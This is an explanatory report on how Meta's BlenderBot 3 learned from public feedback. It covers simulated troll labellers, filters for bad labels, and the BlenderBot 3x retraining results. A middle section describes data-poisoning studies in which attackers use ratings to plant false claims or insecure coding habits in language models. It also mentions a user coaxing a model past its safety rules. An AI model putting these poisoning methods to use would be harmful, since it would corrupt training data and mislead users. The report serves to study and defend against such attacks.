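To test a filter, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, but nobody knows this for feedback from the public. Ju and colleagues built a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which they deliberately corrupted labels. They started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe for the Build-it Break-it Fix-it research. Half were ordinary messages, and the rest were hard for a classifier to judge, such as cruel remarks that contain no rude words.

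The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and gave each type of user its own way of labelling them. Each experiment had only 200 training messages, so there were about 20 users. Half were helpers and half were trolls of a single type.

| Simulated user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
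| Master troll | Hard to judge, both safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, both safe and unsafe | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard, both safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard, both safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Disguised abuse only | Always "safe" |

Ju and colleagues then trained a small safety classifier on the 200 labels and tested it on 1,000 other messages with correct labels, 900 of them safe and 100 unsafe. A classifier that labeled everything safe would be right 90% of the time, so they gave the safe and unsafe groups equal weight in the score. With this scoring, guessing has an error rate of 50%.

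Without filtering, trolls made the classifier much less accurate. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers. When half were ordinary trolls, 40% of all the labels were wrong and the error rate rose to 31%. With lazy trolls it was 16%, because they labeled at random and half of their labels were right by chance.

### How the filters work

A filter has no set of known correct labels, so it must check each user's labels against what the other labels imply. Ju and colleagues did this with cross-validation. They divided the training messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels of the remaining part. They repeated this for each part, so every prediction came from a classifier that had not seen that message's label. A classifier trained on a wrong label might have reproduced it.

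The simplest filters look at one message at a time. Example-level flipping reverses any label that differs from the prediction, while example-level removal deletes the message. Soft bootstrapping, an older method, skips the cross-validation step and keeps every message, but trains the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction:

target = β × label + (1 − β) × prediction

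Suppose a user marks a message unsafe (a label of 1), but the classifier gives it only a 30% chance of being unsafe. If β is 0.8, the classifier trains towards 0.86 instead of 1, so the doubtful label has slightly less effect.

Per-user removal discards everything from a user if the share of their labels that differ from the predictions exceeds a set limit. This loses the good labels of users who troll only some of the time, and it keeps every bad label from users just under the limit. Per-user plus example removal addresses the second problem by removing the worst users and then deleting individual suspicious labels from everyone else.

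The last method, soft per-user robust removal (Soft PURR), never rejects a user outright. It first calculates how far to trust each label:

f(x) = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Here y is the user's label for message x, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. The formula therefore gives the probability that the user's label is right, according to the classifier. Soft PURR then combines this with the user's record:

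score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g

The term g is the average trust in the same user's other labels, and α sets how much weight the message itself gets. The filter deletes any message whose score falls below a threshold.

Suppose two users each mark a message as unsafe, and the classifier gives both messages a 45% chance of being unsafe. Trust in each label is 0.45, so example-level removal would delete both. But trust in the first user's other labels averages 0.9, while trust in the second user's averages 0.2. With α at 0.5, the first label scores 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the second scores 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.325. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and removes the second.

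Ju and colleagues write that Soft PURR becomes the example-level method when α = 0, but in their printed formula this happens at α = 1. At α = 0, the score would depend only on the user's other labels, not on the message.

### What worked

The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each filter and type of troll. "Perfect removal" means the researchers removed the bad data using their knowledge of who the trolls were.

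| Filter | Helpers only | Ordinary | Lazy | Master | Unsafe | Safe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 29% | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| Example-level flipping | 6% | 23% | 11% | 20% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Example-level removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 18% | 21% | 20% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 19% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 23% | 21% | 20% | 38% |
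| Per-user plus example removal | 5% | 12% | 8% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 14% | 21% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the best example-level method cut the error rate from 31% to 19%, and the best user-level method cut it to 12%, close to the 8% achieved by perfect removal. Per-user plus example removal, which uses both a user's record and individual messages, came first or joint first against every type of troll except the gaslight troll. This supports Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-level methods work best, but per-user removal alone did worse than example-level removal against ordinary, master and lazy trolls. Even so, ParlAI's researchers later applied per-user removal to the public's ratings, for a small gain.

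The filters also discarded many good labels. In the test with ordinary trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels were wrong. Per-user plus example removal caught 83% of them, but its precision was 54%, so it threw out nearly as many good labels as bad ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, it left about 77 messages, 18% of them with wrong labels. Example-level removal left about 105, a quarter of them wrong. Soft PURR left the cleanest data, with only about 7% wrong, but this was so few messages (about 54) that the final classifier made more errors than with per-user plus example removal. Losing good labels does more harm in a set of 200 messages than in the tens of thousands of ratings that BlenderBot 3 collected, where a filter could be stricter.

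These results are averages over ten runs, or five for soft bootstrapping and Soft PURR. Ju and colleagues give no margins of error, so a gap of one or two points may be due to chance. The gap between 19% and 12% is larger, and similar gaps appear for master, safe and unsafe trolls.

### Gaslight trolls

No filter helped against gaslight trolls, who send only disguised abuse and mark all of it safe. Soft bootstrapping matched the 21% measured without filtering, and every other method did worse than no filtering, with per-user removal reaching 38%.

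The checking step explains much of this. The classifier that checks one part of the data was trained on the other parts, where the same kind of troll has also marked disguised abuse as safe. The helpers in this experiment send only ordinary messages, so the training data has no disguised abuse with the correct label. The classifier therefore learns to label such messages safe, and because its predictions match the trolls' labels, the trolls look trustworthy. Example-level methods found only 12% of the gaslight messages, and 71% of the messages they flagged were not troll messages.

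The result of per-user removal is harder to explain, and the researchers do not account for it. The classifier's error rate nearly doubled, even though, according to Ju and colleagues' figures, the method removed 63% of the trolls' messages and none from helpful users. One possible cause is that the validation set had only 24 messages, some of them labelled by trolls. The researchers used this set to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as the limit for rejecting a user.

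Even the 21% error rate may understate the harm, because the test used ordinary messages and gaslight trolls teach a classifier to accept disguised abuse. A test made up of disguised abuse would probably have given a higher rate.

Gaslight trolls matter because some real users behave this way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the reply. The equivalent on BlenderBot 3's page would be a user coaxing the bot into an antisemitic remark with polite leading questions, then giving the remark a thumbs-up. Ju and colleagues agreed that the case was realistic but left it for future work.

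One remedy would be to train the checking classifier on labels that trolls can't influence, such as labels from paid, vetted workers. Even a few disguised insults, correctly labeled, would give the classifier examples that contradict the trolls' labels.

### The test on the public's messages

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 user messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers had labelled each message good or bad. For several values of α, Soft PURR identified the bad messages with better precision at a given recall than example-level filtering did. Knowing what else a person had written made it easier to spot that person's bad messages.

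This result is much narrower than the ones from SafetyMix. Users had not labelled their own messages, so the experiment did not test whether a filter can find dishonest labels. Instead of cross-validation, the researchers used an existing safety classifier from the earlier Build-it Break-it Fix-it research and averaged its scores over each user's messages. This tested whether abusive people tend to be abusive more than once. Nobody trained a chatbot on the filtered data to see if it improved.

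The classifier was trained to detect abuse, whereas the crowdworkers could mark a message as bad because it was off topic or made no sense. The sample was also so small that a few very abusive people could account for much of the result.

SafetyMix also differs from BlenderBot 3's public page because its simulated users label their own messages, while visitors to the page rated the bot's. Someone who writes abuse may still rate the bot's replies honestly, and feedback from adversarial conversations on the page was only slightly less reliable than the rest. A filter that discards everything from abusive users would lose many honest ratings, including some about how the bot responds to abuse, which is hard to learn about from polite users.

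### Whether trolls repeat themselves

User-level filtering depends on trolls being what Ju and colleagues call repeat offenders. They have to misbehave often enough under one identity for a pattern to appear.

The public page collected few ratings by which a filter could judge a user. In the data that ParlAI's researchers analysed, only 19% of conversations had any ratings, and those had 94,428 in total, or a little over two each. SafetyMix users had about ten labels each. If a classifier used to check labels is right 80% of the time, its predictions would differ from 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of an ordinary troll's. With ten labels per user, a filter that drops users whose labels differ more than half the time would catch about 81% of the trolls and wrongly drop fewer than 1% of the helpers. With two labels per user, it would catch 46% of the trolls and drop 4% of the helpers.

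Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to learn more from each rating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. Cai and Li suggest secretly generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users will choose the stronger model's reply more often, while careless users will choose at random:

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

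Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model's reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks that reply 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62%, and someone who isn't reading 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's η from their past choices.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each and kept the labels of the 80% who seemed most attentive. A model trained on those labels beat the original model in 64% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the data. A model trained on everyone's labels beat the original 1 to 6 percentage points less often. When the two replies users labeled came from equally good models, the filter had no basis for judging attentiveness and didn't help.

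The method targets carelessness more than malice. Someone who always chose the worse reply would have a very low estimated attentiveness (η), so the filter would probably drop them. But Cai and Li assume that each user's attentiveness stays the same across questions. A troll who rated replies about recipes and homework honestly and lied only about one politician would seem attentive.

That kind of camouflage has defeated a filter in simulation. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and their votes determine a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a test that compares each user's votes with normal voting patterns. The test caught attackers who promoted one chatbot and otherwise voted at random, but missed those who otherwise followed the public ranking. The site could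 catch these attackers by publishing a slightly altered ranking, since their votes would copy the alterations, but larger alterations make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

A determined attacker can also use many accounts. If a site allows each account m votes, someone who needs N votes must obtain about N/m accounts. Login requirements and vote limits therefore make an attack more expensive, but a rich attacker could still pay real people to vote. The Chatbot Arena attack was meant to change a ranking, but the same arithmetic applies to ratings that developers use for training.

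Other filters compare people who rate the same thing, so they don't need a long history for each person. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate a table of typical errors for each rater. Their algorithm guesses the true answers from everyone's votes, works out how often each rater got them wrong, and uses those error rates to improve its guesses, repeating until the results settle. Someone who reliably gives the opposite of the true answer can be useful, because the algorithm can reverse their votes. The method suits paid raters who work through a shared set of questions, but each BlenderBot 3 user saw a different conversation, so nobody else had rated the same reply.

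User-level filtering could also mistake honest people with unusual opinions for trolls. Someone who sincerely finds certain jokes offensive when most people do not would repeatedly give labels that differ from the predictions, much as a troll would. SafetyMix can't measure this risk because its helpers always give the correct label.

### Deliberate poisoning

Most people who troll a chatbot are probably amusing themselves, but someone could also use ratings to train the model to repeat a particular claim or behavior, which researchers call poisoning. Developers often assumed that one person's ratings would have little effect among everyone else's.

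Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*, using language models with about 7 billion parameters. Their simulated attacker could only write messages and rate the replies. The attacker led the model to produce false statements, then used the ratings to reward them. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback, retrained the model, and asked it new questions.

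In one experiment, the attacker promoted claims about an imaginary animal. The attacker's ratings made up 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The model chose the false claim over the true one 5% of the time before the retraining and 65% of the time afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the effect of the bad ratings. In another experiment, on false financial news, the model preferred the false claim in 34% of cases before the attack and in 73% with 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues think the number of bad ratings matters more than their share, because they all push the model in one direction on one subject, while ordinary feedback is about other things. Gaslight trolls posed a similar problem, because the training data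 also had no correct labels on the subject the trolls chose.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When up to 40% of the ratings were bad, in sets of up to 5,000 examples, the model still gave its usual answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 bad ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The attack changed the model's habits more easily than its factual claims. When the attacker rewarded a common kind of insecure programming, the model used it in 60% of its solutions, though only a tenth of the training set was bad ratings.

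The result also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Their figures for DPO are only about 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though they call the effects comparable.

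*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites more reassuring theoretical work, in which an attacker may have to add many false comparisons to mislead a model. The two findings are compatible because Hillel and colleagues needed few ratings to change a multiple-choice answer but a great many to change what the model wrote freely.

An attacker who can alter other people's labels needs fewer bad labels. *SAFER* (2025) chose which labels to reverse with a tool that finds safety-related features inside a reward model. Reversing between 0.5% and 5% of the labels made the reward model substantially worse at judging safety but left its judgement of ordinary chat intact. A member of the public could not do this, because it requires access to the training data. *SAFER* also used the tool to find and clean up bad labels.

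This doesn't show that anyone poisoned BlenderBot 3. A hundred bad ratings would have been about 0.1% of the 94,428 that ParlAI's researchers had, a smaller share than in any of Hillel and colleagues' experiments. Hillel and colleagues also used different training methods from Meta's and trained on the ratings without any user-level filter. A hundred ratings from one account on one odd subject would be easy to notice, and limiting the number of ratings per account would force an attacker to open more accounts.

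### Defences that do not look for trolls

If developers can't identify trolls, they can still limit the damage that any one label could do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) take this approach in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, for models trained on pairs of replies. Reversing a label matters more the more the two replies differ, so Yang and colleagues measure that difference for every pair before training starts. An attacker can't change the measure by lying, because it doesn't depend on which reply the user preferred.

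Yang and colleagues' simplest method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs of replies that could do the most harm, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives the risky ones less weight. Both methods lose useful information even when there are no trolls, because the pairs that are risky if someone has reversed their labels, such as one excellent reply and one terrible one, also teach the model a lot when labeled correctly. They prove limits on how far an attack can push the model, but only for a simplified kind of model, and their tests on more realistic ones are small and preliminary.

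*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 removes its effect, and 0 flips it. Ju and colleagues had tested removal and flipping as separate filters. This method puts both on one scale, so a doubtful label can also get any weight between them.

Other researchers have studied whether raters have a reason to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider raters who sincerely disagree and exaggerate their views to pull the model their way. They prove that, in the worst case, a single such rater can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can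 in the worst case do k times worse than the best possible result.

Under such assumptions, they propose estimating each person's preferences separately and taking the median. If nine people rate a reply 2 and a tenth claims it deserves 100, the average jumps to 11.8 but the median stays at 2. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for ordinary training on human feedback, which comes close to being strategyproof if raters can only choose which reply is better and can't misrepresent how strongly they feel.

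These proofs apply better to people with an agenda than to trolls. A strategyproof method gives everyone a reason to report what they really want, but a troll may want the bot to be vile. The median still helps as long as trolls are a minority and each has only one vote. The median also requires enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, which the public page did not provide.

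### Errors over many rounds of training

Ju and colleagues tested one round of filtering and training. Bad labels missed in one round affect the model that gathers data in the next, and they did not determine whether mistakes would accumulate or correct themselves if a chatbot kept learning from its users.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a version of that experiment with small language models doing simulated shopping tasks. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted, and started the next day with that training. When a model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Over 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts generally ended up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that a larger share always went with a worse result).

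A stricter judge, which accepted only clear verdicts from the simulated user, kept four of five models performing almost as well as models with a perfect judge for two weeks. But it accepted so few attempts that the models slowly declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged themselves.

The rate of decline may be different for chatbots, because conversations, unlike shopping tasks, usually don't have a right answer. Nightly training also left no time for a person to check the new data before the model was trained on it. Meta's researchers trained in large batches and could pay crowdworkers to label a sample of the public's conversations before using them.

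## Retraining on the public's conversations: BlenderBot 3x

In June 2023 Meta's researchers published a report on BlenderBot 3x, a version of BlenderBot 3 that they had retrained on the conversations people shared between 5 August and 17 November 2022. Those conversations contained 2.76 million messages from the bot, but users had rated fewer than one in twenty of them. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a message good or bad, and used it to label the unrated messages. They then trained the chatbot to write more like the good messages and less like the bad ones.

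### What the public's ratings were worth

ParlAI's researchers trained several versions of the reward model on different data. They tested each version on messages that three crowdworkers had all judged the same way. A version trained only on the public's thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs matched the crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Dropping users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A version trained only on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%.

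The researchers also varied the number of messages with crowdworker labels, with and without about 80,000 public ratings.

| Messages with crowdworker labels | Accuracy without public ratings | Accuracy with public ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 5,793 | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Crowdworker labels on fewer than 2,000 messages were therefore more useful than 80,000 public ratings. Typically three people judged each labeled message, so it is fairer to compare the public ratings with about 5,800 individual judgements, which is still only a fourteenth as many.

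In the same table, adding the public's ratings to the first 1,931 labelled messages improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Judging by the next row, about 1,400 more labelled messages would have done the same, so each labelled message was worth roughly 50 to 60 public ratings. With nearly 8,000 labelled messages, adding the public's ratings made no clear difference.

This comparison favours the crowdworkers' labels, because the test measured how well each version predicted crowdworkers' opinions. If a user disliked a reply for a good reason that three crowdworkers could not see, a reward model that matched the user's rating would score lower. Crowdworkers had also labelled users' messages, which the public had no way to rate. The experiment shows that public ratings are a poor substitute for crowdworkers' judgements, but it does not show which better reflects whether a reply pleased the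 person who received it.

For most of the later work, the researchers chose a version they had also trained on older collections of safe and unsafe messages. It was slightly less accurate at judging good and bad replies (87.5%), but it told safe messages from unsafe ones 98.2% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the version that judged replies best. The researchers do not list user-level filtering as part of this version, so they may not have used the filter here.

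### How the Cringe loss works

Meta's researchers had expected to add Director to the next release, but for BlenderBot 3x they used the Cringe loss ("contrastive iterative negative generation"), a newer method that also learns from bad examples. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presented it as easier to apply to an existing model because it changes only the training, while Director needs an extra output layer.

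A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. For a good reply, Adolphs and colleagues use the ordinary loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word of the reply. A bad reply is harder to learn from because the label does not include a better word. The Cringe loss takes an alternative word from the model's own predictions.

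Before a language model chooses a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. A word that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. For each word of a bad reply, the training software finds the k highest-scoring other words and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. It then calculates

L_bad = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad is the score of the word in the bad reply and s_alt is the score of the alternative. The loss is large when the bad word has the higher score, and close to zero when the alternative is well ahead.

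Suppose a user wrote that they had failed their driving test, and the bot replied "You must be hopeless." For the last word, the model gives "hopeless" a score of 3, "disappointed" 2 and "annoyed" 1.5. With k = 2, the software picks "disappointed" 62% of the time and "annoyed" 38% of the time. If it picks "disappointed", the loss is log(1 + e¹), or about 1.31. Training lowers the score of "hopeless" and raises that of "disappointed". Once "hopeless" scores 1 and "disappointed" scores 3, the loss is 0.13, and this example has little further effect on the model.

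The total loss combines both kinds of example:

L = L_good + α × L_bad

The setting α controls how much the bad examples count.

The method treats every word of a bad reply as bad, so in this example it would also push the model slightly away from the harmless words "You must be". It also relies on the model's alternatives being better. If the most likely alternatives to "hopeless" were "stupid" and "pathetic", training would replace one insult with another. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed a reasonably good model, as well as honest labels, which developers of a public chatbot can't count on.

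"Iterative" in the name means that the training is repeated. After the first round, the model writes new replies to the same prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the researchers train on the enlarged collection. In a test with toxic Wikipedia comments, a small BlenderBot gave safe replies 59.4% of the time before training, 94.5% after one round and 99.9% with repeated rounds. Director reached 95.2%. The 99.9% is probably too high, because the classifier that measured safety had also labelled the new replies for training. But Adolphs and colleagues also checked the replies with Google's Perspective, which was not used in training, and the Cringe loss still did well.

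Repeating the process was less useful on the FITS conversations, where people had rated replies for helpfulness. One round raised BlenderBot 2's word overlap with human replies from 14.9 to 17.8 out of 100, and further rounds did not change it. On topics that had not appeared in training, the score was 18.4 after one round but fell to 17.8 after further rounds, perhaps because the model was fitting its training topics too closely.

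### What helped the smaller model

ParlAI's researchers first compared ways of using the public's conversations on the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which takes much less compute to train than the largest version. They scored each resulting model by how often the reward model classified its replies as good and by how many words its replies shared with replies written by members of the laboratory.

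| Data added in training | Replies the reward model approved | Word overlap (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Existing dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| The bot's messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| The bot's messages, with labels from a reward model trained on public ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
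| Only the messages that the main reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad messages, with labels from the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the bot to imitate its users made it worse. Imitating players had worked in the fantasy game LIGHT, which rewarded good acting, but crowdworkers rated a third of the messages from BlenderBot 3's users as bad. A chatbot trained on those messages would ignore questions and insult people more often.

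Using the public's ratings directly helped little. The reward model classified slightly more replies as good, but word overlap fell below the original bot's. Most of the improvement came from using a reward model to label all of the bot's messages, which gave the researchers roughly 22 times as many labelled examples and may also have corrected some of the users' mistaken ratings.

The reward model trained only on public ratings brought the approval rate to 89.5%, nearly matching the main reward model, which was trained with thousands of crowdworker labels. But it produced only about a quarter of the main model's gain in word overlap. The public's ratings therefore had some value, though they were far more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly.

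How much the bad examples helped also depends on the measure. Including them barely changed the approval rate, from 90.3% to 90.4%, but raised word overlap from 16.64 to 17.48.

The approval rates may overstate the improvement because the main reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results. A chatbot trained on a classifier's labels can learn to produce responses that the classifier wrongly approves, so its score may rise faster than its quality. Word overlap, which does not depend on the reward model, also improved, but only by 1.24 points in total, and it is a crude measure of conversation.

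The researchers also give two different approval rates for the last row of the table, which covers the second round. The text of their report has 90.4%, while their table has 94.5%. They probably took the figure in the text from the wrong row, because 90.4% is the result after one round, and they call the second round their best.

Some of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain could also have come from imitating a better model, since most of the messages it was trained on came from one with 175 billion parameters. This effect seems to have been minor, because adding all of the bot's messages without labels raised the approval rate by only about a point. It would not arise when the researchers retrained the largest model.

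### Retraining the largest model

To build BlenderBot 3x, the researchers started again from OPT, the language model behind BlenderBot 3. They fine-tuned it on the original crowdworker data and the public's conversations, in three rounds using the Cringe loss. The reward model and an updated safety classifier labelled the bot's messages as good or bad.

The researchers added a rule based on Ju and colleagues' work on trolls. If a user had sent unsafe messages, they discarded the approved replies to that user and kept the bad ones as examples of what to avoid. For example, if someone swore at the bot and later asked how long to boil an egg, they would discard a good answer but keep a nonsensical one as a negative example. The rule didn't require the user to have rated anything, which was useful because so few people did. It guarded against learning from replies that had only seemed acceptable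 in an abusive conversation, but it would not have caught a troll who stayed polite.

The rule also removed many examples of the bot responding well to hostile people, so the model had to learn to do this from other data, such as the safety conversations in the original crowdworker data. The researchers did not train the largest model without the rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

After looking at the model's errors, the researchers made further changes for the second round. They wrote simple rules to catch poor replies that the reward model had missed, especially ones with repeated phrases or characters or without proper punctuation. They also used a label only if the reward model was more than 80% confident in it. Because the reward model made these errors, its scores alone could not be used to judge whether the chatbot had improved.

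For the main test, the researchers therefore had crowdworkers judge the models' replies. Each model wrote replies to 213 of the public's conversations, all of which had safe content and had not been used to train the reward model.

| Crowdworkers' judgement | BlenderBot 3 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 (BlenderBot 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
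| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Ignored the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Other fault | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. More than half of that improvement came from a drop in replies that were off topic or ignored the user. Nonsensical replies became more common after the first round and fell well below their original level only after the third.

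The overall gain is too large to be luck. Even if each conversation supplied just one independent judgement, the 9.1-point difference would be about three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance variation. The individual steps between successive rounds are too small to be certain. The drop in inappropriate replies, from 1.3% to 0.4%, may reflect only a few messages. It also comes from conversations the researchers had chosen for being safe, so it can't show how BlenderBot 3x would have handled the people who caused most of the trouble in 2022.

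The gain also doesn't measure what the public's feedback achieved by itself. Users supplied conversations about what they wanted to discuss, but the judgements of good and bad came from a reward model that had learned mostly from crowdworkers, and crowdworkers also judged the final test. The conversations do seem to have been essential, because the smaller model did not improve when the researchers used the Cringe loss with existing dialogue datasets instead.

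The choice of language model mattered about as much as the retraining. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama, a newer family of language models from Meta, on the original BlenderBot 3 data. Crowdworkers judged 75.8% of replies from the 65-billion-parameter version good, 9.5 points below BlenderBot 3. Llama was smaller than OPT, the model underlying BlenderBot 3, but the researchers suggested another reason for the gap. OPT's training text included Reddit discussions, while Llama's did not focus on dialogue.

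### The test with the public

Behrooz and colleagues write that one reason to deploy a research chatbot is to compare two versions of a model on real users. ParlAI's researchers did this by putting BlenderBot 3x on the public page. Across 957 conversations in total, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's. Thumbs-downs fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

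The rise in thumbs-ups is a stronger result than the fall in thumbs-downs. If the conversations were as long as the earlier ones and each model had half of them, users would have given BlenderBot 3x about 200 thumbs-ups and BlenderBot 3 about 120. A few enthusiastic users could account for part of that gap, but probably not all of it. On the same assumptions, BlenderBot 3x would have received about 80 thumbs-downs and BlenderBot 3 about 95, a difference that could easily be chance.

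Users' reasons for giving a thumbs-down only partly match the crowdworkers' judgements. Users flagged fewer messages from BlenderBot 3x as off topic (0.30%, down from 0.67%) or inappropriate (0.07%, down from 0.15%), but more as nonsensical (0.52%, up from 0.38%) and more as repetitive. Each of these percentages represents a few dozen clicks at most.

A change of audience could also affect the thumbs-down rate more than a change of model. Users gave BlenderBot 3 a thumbs-down on about 2.2% of its messages in the autumn of 2022 and 1.63% in this later test, though the only change the researchers mention is the updated safety classifier. That drop is more than twice the difference between the two models' rates. The researchers do not say whether the page assigned visitors to the models at random, so the people who used BlenderBot 3x may have differed from those who used its predecessor.

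### The data release and the end of the demo

Meta kept its promise to share the conversations. ParlAI's researchers put the release at 6.2 million messages in their report's introduction and at about 5.9 million in the section on the release, without explaining the difference. The release also included users' ratings and written complaints, and crowdworkers' labels for about 23,000 messages. Users had agreed not to type names, addresses or other personal details, and the researchers ran software to remove any they typed anyway. The researchers argued that such releases mattered because academic researchers could not see the data from commercial chatbots.

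ParlAI also provided a ready-made version of the data without hostile users. It includes only conversations in which a safety classifier flagged none of the person's messages, a much stricter test than the 5% cut-off in the researchers' own analysis. This filter makes the data cleaner but also removes, for example, people whose innocent messages the classifier flagged by mistake.

According to Meta AI's launch announcement in August 2022, the company would retrain the model on feedback, put it back online, look for more mistakes and retrain it again. BlenderBot 3x went through that cycle only once. The three rounds behind it all used conversations from the same autumn, and the reward model scored the new replies. The public supplied one batch of training data and then briefly tested the result. One cycle can't show whether the bot would have kept improving or would eventually have declined,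 as the models did in Kongsilp's simulations.

Meta closed the project in June 2023, according to The New York Times, the same month it published the report on BlenderBot 3x. The researchers do not mention a closure in the report, but offer the deployment as a blueprint for future community projects. ParlAI's older project page still describes the demo as live and the sharing of data as "coming next". The owner of ParlAI's code repository archived it on 3 November 2023, leaving the code available but read-only.

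At least one research team used the released conversations within weeks. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) looked for signs of a good reply in how people continued the conversation, rather than in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That approach suits this collection because nearly every message from the bot has an answer but very few have a rating.

### How later systems learn from their users

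More recent methods also try to work without ratings, and some don't use paid labels either. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) builds on the observation that a model often corrects itself after reading a user's objection. For each exchange, the training software gives the model the conversation, its reply and the user's next message, and works out how the model would have replied had it seen that message first. It then trains the model to reply that way without seeing the message.

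The researchers tested this on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the model followed instructions better without losing other abilities. Their method avoids paying crowdworkers, but it also loses the crowdworkers' judgements, which had helped most with BlenderBot 3x. Without them, there is no independent label to check against when a user's next message is malicious or mistaken.

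Most of this work still uses batches of stored conversations, as Meta did. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses each person's earlier conversations as well as their follow-up messages, so the model can learn what that person prefers. Its experiments used a fixed dataset. The researchers expect a deployed model to improve much more if it keeps updating from its own conversations, but they did not test this.

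*Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a commercial medication assistant, used by thousands of people a day, that asks about symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. The developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on stored conversation logs, and they periodically select live conversations that went badly or were hard to judge and use them to improve the process. They tested the new model alongside the previous one for four weeks, with a significant share of users on each. The trial was far larger than Meta's, which used 957 conversations, and because both models ran over the same weeks, a change in the audience would affect both.

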